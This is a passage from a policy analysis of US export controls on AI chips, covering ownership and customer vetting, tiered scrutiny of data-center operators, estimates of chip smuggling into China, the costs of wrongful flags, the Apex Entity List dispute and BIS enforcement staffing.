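Legal 500's *CBP Expands Requirements For Foreign Importers Of Record And For Customs Brokers* (2026) describes a fairly strict ownership test that US customs recently wrote. The test counts anyone who owns at least 25% of an importer or exercises substantial control over it, through any number of corporate layers. Setting up a US subsidiary is not enough to make an importer American. Officials can also look at where the company operates, whom it employs and what it owns. Hao Global, the Texas shell company in the Gatekeeper case, would have had trouble passing those checks.

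Customers are harder to vet. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) on certain chip exports to China calls for the recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access. The November 2026 rule goes further. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it can apply when a data center serves a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company. An operator knows who its customers are but may not know whom they work for. Even if vetting confirms that the operator asks them, they may not answer truthfully.

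A chipmaker's commercial partner badge is much weaker evidence than any of this. The chipmaker gives the badge to companies it wants to sell to or through, and it earns money when they buy more. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's partner program within months of its founding, and BIS has since put it on the Entity List. A badge should have a likelihood ratio of 1 until someone counts how often partners divert chips. If a partner has agreed to location checks and site visits, the score should include the results.

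### Operators, sites and resellers

An honest operator can have a badly guarded site. For example, a cloud company might run nine data centers of its own and rent a few racks in a tenth building, where the landlord's staff control the doors. The company's ownership and customer checks would cover all ten sites, but its physical security would cover only nine.

The list of preapproved chip recipients for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) identifies them by company name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) has an address column for Emirati companies, but it contains only the word "reserved". Approval of a US company on the list also covers its subsidiaries, but approval of UAE government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors.

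An unvetted reseller could apparently handle chips on their way to an approved operator. The UAE chip exemption requires approval of the final recipient and every end user but doesn't mention the companies in between. The supplement explicitly states that purchasers and intermediaries need no approval under a separate exception for military and other sensitive goods.

A simple solution would be to give a chip the operator's lower priority only after a location check places it at an approved site. Until then, the chip may still be in a reseller's warehouse, so its score should be based on the reseller's record.

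### From validated end users to the current exceptions

Since 2007, BIS has used validated end-user status to let approved companies receive certain goods without a license for each shipment, and in 2024 it extended this status to data centers. Besides the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports described earlier, one version of the data-center program included a condition close to a location check. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, says that applicants for "national" validated status had to show they could verify that chips had not left the destination country, and that delay-based checks were one accepted method.

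That version was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says it never enforced, so there is no evidence of whether the condition worked. In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that the administration had dropped its plan to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The November rule then removed the data-center program along with the rest, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

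Two exceptions now give favored operators lighter treatment. Both concern licenses, and neither changes the order in which anyone would review alerts.

| | US-headquartered companies | Preapproved parties in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | UAE |
| Who qualifies | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | UAE government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight US companies with their subsidiaries |
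| Individual vetting | None required by the exception | Case-by-case review for new commercial applicants |
| Main condition | Monthly reports on transactions | The final recipient and all end users must have approval |
| Expiry | None stated | April 6, 2027, for G42 and Core42 |

The American exception applies based on where a company is headquartered, without any vetting. On its face, it could cover a shell company run from Texas that sends servers to Malaysia, as long as someone files the reports. A US company with a Chinese parent, such as Aivres, still needs a license under a separate rule because of its parent.

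Approval in the UAE comes closer to vetting. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) says BIS will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" alongside national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, which may be enough time to check documents and ownership but is short for inspecting several data centers.

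The UAE documents also differ on when approval ends. The rule's introduction says G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies, must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by April 6, 2027. The supplement says their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Exporters would be safer following the supplement because it is part of the regulations.

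Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that UAE approvals do not override the other controls on end uses and end users, including the new one on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the same of the American exception. Under either exception, an approved operator could still need a license because of its customers, even if every chip is at the right address.

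### Evidence from trusted traders in customs

The US Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) is a voluntary program in which companies certify the security of their supply chains in return for faster border crossings and less scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that US Customs and Border Protection could not show whether members' shipments faced fewer examinations and delays, because of errors in its data.

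The European Union's equivalent is authorized economic operator status. Customs services grant it after checking a company's compliance record, bookkeeping and finances, and one type also requires a security check. Holders can expect fewer inspections but can lose the status if they stop meeting the conditions. The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that member countries applied the program unevenly.

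Neither audit shows whether trusted traders smuggle less. A low number of seizures from members wouldn't show it either, because officers inspect members less often. As with resellers, a fair comparison would use rates, in this case the share of random inspections that find smuggled goods.

Smugglers also have more reason to seek vetted status as it becomes more valuable. From January 5, 2027, a foreign importer must have CTPAT validation or use a customs broker that has it, according to Mayer Brown's *CBP Issues Interim Final Rule Restricting Foreign Importers Of Record* (2026). Only Canadian companies can currently obtain validation as foreign importers, so most others will need a validated broker. An importer that could not pass the checks itself may look for a broker willing to let it use the broker's status.

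CBP has tried to make it risky for a company to lend its name to someone else's imports. If a broker's foreign client neither owns nor is buying the goods, the broker must itself act as the importer. CBP can also suspend immediate-delivery privileges over a false declaration of an importer's status. BIS could apply the same principle to chips by holding a trusted operator responsible for any server it accepts on someone else's behalf.

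### A possible three-tier design

The tiers and numbers below are invented, and BIS would need to adjust them after a trial.

| | Trusted | Standard | Close watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Vetted operators, at approved sites | Operators with neither vetting nor serious problems | Operators that refused questions or gave false answers |
| Time to explain a missing reply | 14 days | 7 days | 2 days |
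| Review order | Vetting lowers the risk score | Score unchanged | Ahead of alerts with similar scores |
| Random audits of low-scoring alerts | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Full inventory check | Every year | Only when a case requires it | Every six months |

Trusted operators would accept a yearly inventory check that standard operators would not face. In return, they would get more time and fewer questions about individual chips.

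The random audits would deter trusted operators the least. If an operator's diverted chips have caused ten low-scoring alerts, the chance that auditors pick at least one of those alerts is 18% in the trusted tier, 40% in the standard tier and 89% under close watch. A trusted operator might accept an 18% risk, so the yearly inventory check would have to provide most of the deterrence in that tier.

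Vetting should lower an alert's score only once. If it has already reduced the alert's probability, moving the alert to the back of the queue counts the vetting twice. The reduction also needs a limit. In the earlier example, an onward-shipment record had a likelihood ratio of 20. A ratio of 0.05 for a vetted operator would cancel that out, making a suspicious alert look average. With a minimum ratio of 0.2 for vetting, the same alert would have four times the base-rate odds.

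Some rules should be the same in every tier:

- A person reviews any unexplained loss of contact with a large cluster. At a base rate of 1 in 500, an alert about 20,000 chips represents 40 expected diverted chips.
- A contradicted location goes to a reviewer immediately, whoever runs the site.
- BIS chooses the auditors. In the New York case, an insider allegedly arranged a "friendly" one.
- Trusted status expires unless BIS renews it, and BIS can suspend it sooner for a false inventory, a refused visit or an unreported change of owner.

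The Bureau of Industry and Security has taken similar status away before, when it removed companies from the older validated end-user program in December 2024. If an operator loses its status for chip alerts, reviewers should also reopen recent alerts that they closed because they trusted the operator. An operator shouldn't lose its status over a network failure that it reports honestly, because that would give operators a reason to hide problems.

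A private monitor could do some of this work. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, by Kit Conklin, proposes a "trusted trade" program in which a third party works with BIS and a chip company. Conklin argues that officials should combine location data with information about an operator's owners, leaders, behavior and controls on cloud access. He is an executive at Exiger, a compliance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

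### What tiers could gain, and how they could fail

Suppose there are 10,000 alerts, 100 of those alerts come from real diversion, and reviewers can open 500. Trusted operators produce 6,000 of the alerts and everyone else produces 4,000. With tiers, reviewers randomly open 120 alerts from trusted operators and 380 from everyone else. The table compares this with picking all 500 at random.

| | Diversions at trusted operators | Diversions elsewhere | Found without tiers | Found with tiers |
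|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before smugglers adapt | 10 | 90 | 5 | About 9 |
| After 50 diversions move to trusted operators | 60 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The tiers nearly double the number of diversions found, until smugglers respond. Once half of all diversions go through vetted operators, the tiers do no better than chance, and above half they do worse. A smuggler could buy a vetted operator, rent space in its building or bribe an employee. BIS would see the change only if it kept auditing vetted operators at random.

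Light scrutiny of unvetted buyers has a different weakness, which is that smugglers can spread purchases across shell companies. An exception in the Diffusion Rule would have let each company in a partly restricted country receive about 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license, with no country-wide limit. rebuilding.tech warned that smugglers could form shell companies online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Ten such companies could have received about 17,000 chips a year. Linked companies should therefore share a single allowance under any exception for small operators.

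The savings in staff time are uncertain. BIS expected the UAE rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year and save applicants 25 hours in total. That estimate excludes the time officials spend reviewing applications, which could be much longer. It also doesn't cover alerts, which could number in the thousands at one large operator.

Trusted status would be easier for large companies to get. The eight US companies on the UAE list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. If vetting cost $200,000 (an invented figure), that would be $2 per chip for an operator with 100,000 chips and $400 per chip for one with 500. Even $400 is under 2% of what the Gatekeeper network paid per chip, so delay might hurt a small company more than the fee would. BIS could let small operators qualify one site at a time and give them credit for a record of valid location replies.

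Reviewers may also stop reading alerts about familiar companies. BIS could test for this by hiding the operator's name and tier on a random tenth of alerts. If reviewers investigate 30% of those alerts but only 5% of similar ones that show a trusted name, they are relying on the name more than the evidence.

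## The costs of missed diversions and wrongly flagged operators

Reviewers may miss a diversion if they scrutinize a trusted operator less closely, but they will disrupt honest companies if they treat every silent server as a smuggling case. To decide how much scrutiny an alert deserves, BIS needs a rough idea of how much harm each mistake does. Researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers have taken to China, but hardly anyone has measured the harm to wrongly flagged operators.

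### What a missed diversion costs

The most direct harm from a missed diversion is that a barred user gains computing power. In The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia says Chinese developers still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* relays a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed a model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad. Nvidia has called such smuggling claims "far-fetched".

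How much a diverted chip helps its user depends on what else the user can get. US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia's best chips remain banned. But a diverted H200 presumably matters less to a company that can buy one legally than to a military laboratory that can't.

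Smugglers reuse routes that work. In the Singapore case, two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions. If the servers were diverted, an alert that stopped sales after the fifth transaction would have prevented the other 36. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, and that the networks were still active.

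Slow enforcement may also weaken deterrence, though nobody has measured by how much. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't add it to the Entity List until November 2026, after more than a year without additions to the list. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) notes that smuggling networks keep switching intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies they use.

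### How many chips have reached China

The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100 equivalents based on its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. It estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power.

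The estimate blends two calculations, each of which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times over:

- The diversion calculation starts from alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It subtracts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then adds for undetected smuggling. The median is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
- The resale calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each sells in a year, then adds chips that bypass dealers. The median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

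The detection rate matters most in the first calculation. Suppose 150,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases reached China. If those cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000, but if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

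Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of the alleged total. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 chips it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them. Blending the two calculations also narrows the final range, perhaps too much, because some chips probably appear in both.

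The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also made an estimate, using news reports and Chinese online listings, but it considered the listings' stock figures patchy and probably unreliable. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress figure based on an assumed smuggling rate. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* covers an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a comparison of trade statistics.

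| Source of estimate | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | News reports and dealers' sales |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS figure projected forward |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged cases and dealers' sales |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips | Assumes 4% of planned US production |
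| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | Over 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Model of production and destinations |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–2025 | Over $3 billion through Malaysia | China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports, Malaysia $0.6 billion of exports |

The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale calculation follows the CNAS method. The trade gap is separate evidence, although two countries' statistics can also differ because they classify goods or record their origin differently.

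The SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts is hard to compare with the others. Tom's Hardware divides it by the rated power of a single chip to get between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips. If the figure also includes the rest of each server, at about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the number falls to 1.2 million.

Nvidia disputes the scale of diversion. A company spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* puts it at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases" and says tens of millions of Nvidia's processors are in service in approved countries. If the total were 20 million, half a percent would be 100,000 chips.

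Court cases also lag behind the smuggling, sometimes by years. On October 1, 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million that he allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Epoch AI's list of cases, published in April 2026, does not include him.

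### What a wrong flag costs

Answering a written question might take an honest operator a few hours. An inspection takes more staff time and may require a lawyer. Costs rise much faster if a supplier or official holds a shipment, because the operator still has to pay for its building, power contract and loans.

Suppose an operator rents out chips at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour each, and a wrong flag delays delivery by 30 days. The operator would lose about $92,000 in rent on 64 chips, $2.9 million on 2,048 chips and $28.8 million on 20,000 chips. A wrong flag therefore does more harm when the order is large, as does a missed diversion.

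Suspicion can also drive away lenders, customers and advisers. ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports that Alibaba dropped dozens of lobbyists after the Pentagon put the company on a list of those it accuses of helping China's military. Alibaba's US-traded shares fell about 14% over four trading days in November 2026 as reports linked it to Megaspeed, according to Levi's *Alibaba Faces Securities Lawsuit Over Allegedly Undisclosed Ties to Suspected Chinese Spy*, a lawyer's notice to investors about a suit against the company. The fall doesn't measure the cost of a false positive, because the reports also involved an alleged spy and nobody has established that the suspicion was wrong.

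No one seems to have directly measured how much wrongful flags harm operators. The published figures mostly cover the cost of building a tracking system. BIS could collect better data by asking every operator it clears how many days and chip-hours the operator lost to the review and how much it spent on legal fees. The answers would need checking, since a company that hopes for lighter treatment has a reason to exaggerate.

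### The argument that tracking drives buyers away

Industry's best argument is that wrongly flagging one company can drive away other buyers. They hear about it, wonder whether they will be next, and some choose a non-American supplier. Once they have built their software around that supplier's chips, switching back is expensive. A few mistakes could therefore cost American companies years of sales and leave more of the world's data centers running on Chinese chips, which would defeat part of the purpose of export controls.

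A loose precedent is Congress's 1998 decision to put commercial communications satellites under ITAR, the same export rules that cover missiles. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, writes in Townhall that foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts, and that Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, which means many silent chips would not have been diverted. It also describes how even a rumor can cause diplomatic friction. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

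The evidence that many buyers would leave is weaker than the argument that they would. The satellite rules applied to every sale, whereas a good ranking would disturb only a few buyers. Tiahrt also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States bans Nvidia's best chips there and Beijing reportedly discourages purchases of others, so Huawei's growth is weak evidence of how a Malaysian cloud company would react to an inspection.

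CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* predicts the opposite effect. It argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers toward Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. Neither side can yet count the customers gained or lost because of location checks, since Nvidia only began requiring some customers to use its tool on November 30, 2026.

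### When an action is worth its cost

BIS should act on an alert when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of acting plus the expected harm to an innocent operator:

$$p \cdot s \cdot L > c + (1 - p) \cdot H$$

Here *p* is the probability of diversion, *s* the chance that the action helps if there is a diversion, *L* the loss from the diversion, *c* the cost of the action to BIS, and *H* the harm if the operator is innocent.

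The table applies the rule to alerts A to D from the risk-score example. It assumes a loss of $30,000 per chip and an inspection that costs $20,000, has a 50% chance of success and causes $100,000 of harm if the operator is innocent. These values are invented, though the loss per chip is close to the purchase price, which was $25,000 to $34,000 in the four largest cases on Epoch AI's list. The table's figures are calculated from unrounded probabilities.

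| Alert | Chips | Probability | Expected benefit | Cost plus expected harm | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.0002 | $24 | $120,000 | No |
| B | 2,048 | 0.24 | $7.5 million | $96,000 | Yes |
| C | 20,000 | 0.0001 | $30,000 | $120,000 | No |
| D | 64 | 0.29 | $275,000 | $91,000 | Yes |

For D, the loss would be 64 × $30,000 = $1.92 million. Multiplying this by the probability that D is guilty and the 50% chance of success gives an expected benefit of about $275,000. The inspection would cost $20,000, plus an expected 0.71 × $100,000 = $71,000 in harm, which counts only if D is innocent.

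A written query is much cheaper. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success, costs BIS $500 and causes $1,000 of harm, for a total of $1,500. BIS should send the query for C, where the expected benefit is about $12,000, but not for A, where it is only $10. A reviewer could still close A automatically if the chips reply.

The 50% chance of success needs particular care because inspectors in Malaysia can't bring back chips that are already in China. Their visit helps only if it leads officials to stop the next shipment or recover chips still on the way.

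### Which conclusions are fragile

A chip's purchase price is a poor measure of the loss from its diversion. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so some buyers value them at $45,000 to $60,000 each. The harm to US security could be far larger or smaller, depending on who uses the chips. It therefore makes sense to calculate how much the estimated loss per chip would have to change to alter the decision.

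| Decision at $30,000 per chip | Loss per chip at which it would change |
|---|---|
| Inspect B | Below about $385 |
| Inspect D | Below about $10,000 |
| Don't inspect C | Above about $120,000 |
| Send C a query | Below about $3,700 |
| Don't send A a query | Above about $4.7 million |

The decisions about A and B would stay the same for almost any plausible loss per chip, but the decision about C is less certain. If stopping one diverted shipment also prevented four later ones of the same size, the loss per chip would be $150,000 and inspecting C would be justified.

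Inspecting D also stops being worthwhile if a wrong inspection causes more than about $357,000 of harm, roughly the price of 12 chips. If industry is right that other buyers react to a single mistake, the harm could easily reach that level. Inspecting B would still be worthwhile even if a wrong inspection delayed all its chips for 30 days, because the expected harm would rise to only about $2.2 million.

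These decisions also depend on the base rate of real diversion among alerts. If it were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, B's inspection would still be justified, but D's inspection and C's query would not.

### Notice, answers and corrections

Remedies for wrongly flagged operators reduce the harm in the formula, and a quick answer from the operator may also settle the alert. A useful notice would list the serial numbers, the date of the failed check and the evidence BIS would accept, such as a signed reply from each chip. The notice need not reveal a bank report or informant. BIS would have to delay it when it might tip off a smuggler.

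Companies can also leave customers uninformed, and an honest buyer can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. According to a House committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times, Nvidia's top lawyer said he may not have told Southeast Asian customers about an October 2025 decision to block sales.

Corrections also have to reach everyone who used the wrong record. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia on the Entity List, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the company was not a Malaysian entity, data-center operator or tenant, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal*. "PT" in a name usually indicates an Indonesian company. BIS may have chosen the wrong country, or it may know of a Malaysian address that the ministry doesn't. When BIS corrects such an error, it should recalculate every score that relied on it and tell any company that acted on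 the old score.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List only if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (BIS, 2025). It can also list an address without naming a company, which restricts everyone who uses that address. This could hurt an honest tenant in a shared data center, although the building's owner or operator may ask BIS to remove the listing.

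Removing a company from the Entity List is harder than adding one. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A department that disagrees can take the matter as high as the President. The committee has 30 days to decide on a removal request, but BIS reviews the request first, which can take longer, and the restrictions stay in force throughout. The committee's decision is final within the agency.

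PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* puts the work of preparing a removal request at about 15 hours, which seems low for a company that must prove where thousands of chips are. Requests can succeed, though. In November 2025, BIS removed one Chinese entity after reviewing additional information (BIS, *Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025).

A listing can do far more harm than an inspection, so it should require a higher probability of diversion. Suppose listing a diverter has a 50% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, while listing an innocent company costs it $500 million. Ignoring BIS's own costs, the listing is worthwhile only if the probability of diversion is above 50%. The legal standard, "reasonable cause," sets no percentage, and a lower probability could probably meet it.

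### The dispute over Apex

BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, along with Megaspeed on November 23, 2026. The rule took effect that day, two days before its official publication. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised to pursue "all legal avenues", according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba does not appear to have filed a challenge by early December.

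The public evidence is mostly financial. Company records show that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for contractual obligations. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and that such prepayments were common between data centers and their customers.

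Alibaba can argue that Apex was an ordinary customer protecting its prepayment, and that the US government long allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. BIS could answer that a company with a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment might take possession of it, and that Apex helped finance a business under investigation for diversion. BIS has not said whether this was its reasoning, and Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* says it is unclear which findings led to the listing.

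Alibaba's denial and the "significant risk" that BIS cited could both be true, because a company that has never diverted a chip might still do so. In *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, an analyst objects to restrictions based on presumed risk instead of proven violations. Waiting for proof would protect innocent companies better, but it would also give a diverter more time to buy chips.

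Alibaba's October court victory doesn't settle the matter because it concerned the Pentagon's separate list. The judge ruled only that the government could not deny companies Pentagon contracts for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba.

Location records for the pledged equipment would help. If nearly all the chips had replied from Speedmatrix's sites since delivery, Alibaba would have a stronger case for removal. If many had never replied, BIS could raise that with Apex and ask whether it had ever controlled those chips. Even if every chip had replied, the records would not show what Apex might do with the equipment if Speedmatrix defaulted, so BIS would also need to see the pledge agreement.

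## Staff available to review alerts at export agencies

Even if a risk score ranks the alerts well, staff still have to read them, call the supplier and sometimes visit a data center in a country such as Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reportedly has fewer than 200 special agents, who also investigate every other kind of export it controls, including some firearms.

### Which offices would handle an alert

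The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* describes the offices that would probably deal with a missing chip in Johor.

- The Office of Enforcement Analysis studies intelligence and looks for foreign companies to blacklist. Its analysts would be the natural people to triage alerts.
- Export control officers live abroad, where they check on buyers and work with local governments.
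- Special agents in the Office of Export Enforcement investigate suspected violations and build cases for prosecutors. Some of them work from FBI offices.
- Engineers in the licensing arm determine whether a particular chip needed a license, and testify in court. In 2025, BIS had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 agents.

BIS completed over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in the last fiscal year before that request. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counts 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. These figures cover all controlled goods and include checks made before BIS grants a license.

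In 2025, BIS had 12 officers abroad in ten cities. Singapore was the only one of those cities in Southeast Asia, where most of the known chip cases took place, so at most three officers were based in the region. Agents from the United States also travel to do checks in areas that no officer covers.

### Funded, requested and filled posts

Budget documents count positions that Congress has funded or that BIS has requested, which can differ from the number of people working at the agency. The table lists these counts separately. The US fiscal year starts on October 1, so fiscal 2027 has already begun.

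| | Funded, fiscal 2024 | Funded, fiscal 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2027 | People in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BIS | 585 | About 629 (inferred) | 1,077 | 533 at the end of fiscal 2024 |
| Enforcement unit | 247 | 299 | 669 | – |
| Special agents | – | – | 290 more | About 150 in 2025, fewer than 200 in November 2026 |
| Officers abroad | – | 25 | 65 | 12 in 2025, about a dozen in November 2026 |

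The enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the July testimony of the head of BIS. The November counts come from The Atlantic, as relayed by the conservative outlet RedState in *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). If both sets of figures are right, about half of the 25 overseas posts are either empty or held by people who aren't special agents.

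BIS probably has well under 150 analysts, though these figures don't show the number. Subtracting the agents from the 299 enforcement posts leaves at least 100, which include analysts, managers, support staff, the office that enforces antiboycott rules, and vacancies.

The 1,077 positions in the 2027 request are almost certainly a total that includes existing posts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) quotes BIS as seeking "$450 million and 1,077 positions", while Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, describes an addition of 1,077. But the increases that BIS has named add up to only 448: 370 in the enforcement unit, 38 engineers and 40 people for tariff investigations. BIS also used the same wording a year earlier, when it asked for "$303 million and 830 positions", and a table in that request shows that 830 meant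 585 existing posts plus 245 new ones. Subtracting 448 from 1,077 gives the figure of about 629 positions for fiscal 2026.

The 40 extra overseas officers seem to be among the 290 new agents, which would leave about 250 new agents for the United States. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* lists 290 agents and 23 support specialists, and Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* adds 57 analysts for the Office of Enforcement Analysis. Those three groups already add up to the 370 without counting the 40 officers separately.

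BIS may not get all of this. For fiscal 2026 it asked for an increase from $191 million to $303 million, and Congress gave it $235 million, which covered 39% of the requested increase. That was more than the $211 million in a Senate committee's bill (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The enforcement unit gained 52 posts over its 2024 level instead of the 226 requested.

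Congress had not enacted a full 2027 budget by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), and a summary by the committee's Democrats shows the full $450 million for BIS. But Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed none of its 2027 spending bills by late November. A stopgap law keeps spending at roughly 2026 levels until December 11.

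The White House has since sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap, which would last until March 31, 2027. None of the exceptions named in Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) is for BIS. BIS will also need to train new agents once it can hire them, so roughly the present staff would review any early alerts from Nvidia's tool.

### What officials and auditors say about the limits

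In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee in February that his enforcement unit's resources were "spread thin" and that violators exploited its limited numbers. Kessler said in July that officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The 2026 budget request lists an average of 26 cases per agent in one place and 23 in another, plus 19 leads. FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work typically handle 6 to 10 cases.

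BIS predicted that 193 more agents would reduce its average caseload from 23 cases per agent to about 10. That would happen only if the new agents added no cases, so that the 3,450 cases held by 150 agents were divided among 343. But officials also promise that more agents will mean more investigations.

GAO, which was not asking for money as Peters and Kessler were, found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016 and could not show the analysis behind its staffing requests. BIS counts its licenses and end-use checks but does not track the hours each one takes. The Commerce Department agreed to write a workforce plan.

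Losing experienced people may matter as much as the number of posts. RedState, citing CBS News, reports that former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months. If most of them worked at BIS, their departure would roughly offset the 52 new enforcement posts. The Atlantic reported that BIS agents had joined the Commerce Secretary's security detail, usually three or four at a time, which is only about 2% of the agents. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against the secretary. Its inspector general opened a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on November 20.

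Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Peters's figures, which show that enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, give him some support. But much of the money comes from large companies, such as the chip-design firm Cadence, which paid $95 million. A shell company like Hao Global has little money to pay a fine, so judging agents by revenue could draw them away from chip-smuggling cases.

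Around late 2022, CSIS reported that the main databases BIS used to monitor trade crashed routinely. GAO found in 2025 that licensing records were still spread over several classified and unclassified systems. The Energy Department told GAO that searching them was time-consuming, and that its staff might not know when BIS had written a risk report on a foreign buyer. An analyst reviewing a location alert might need that report.

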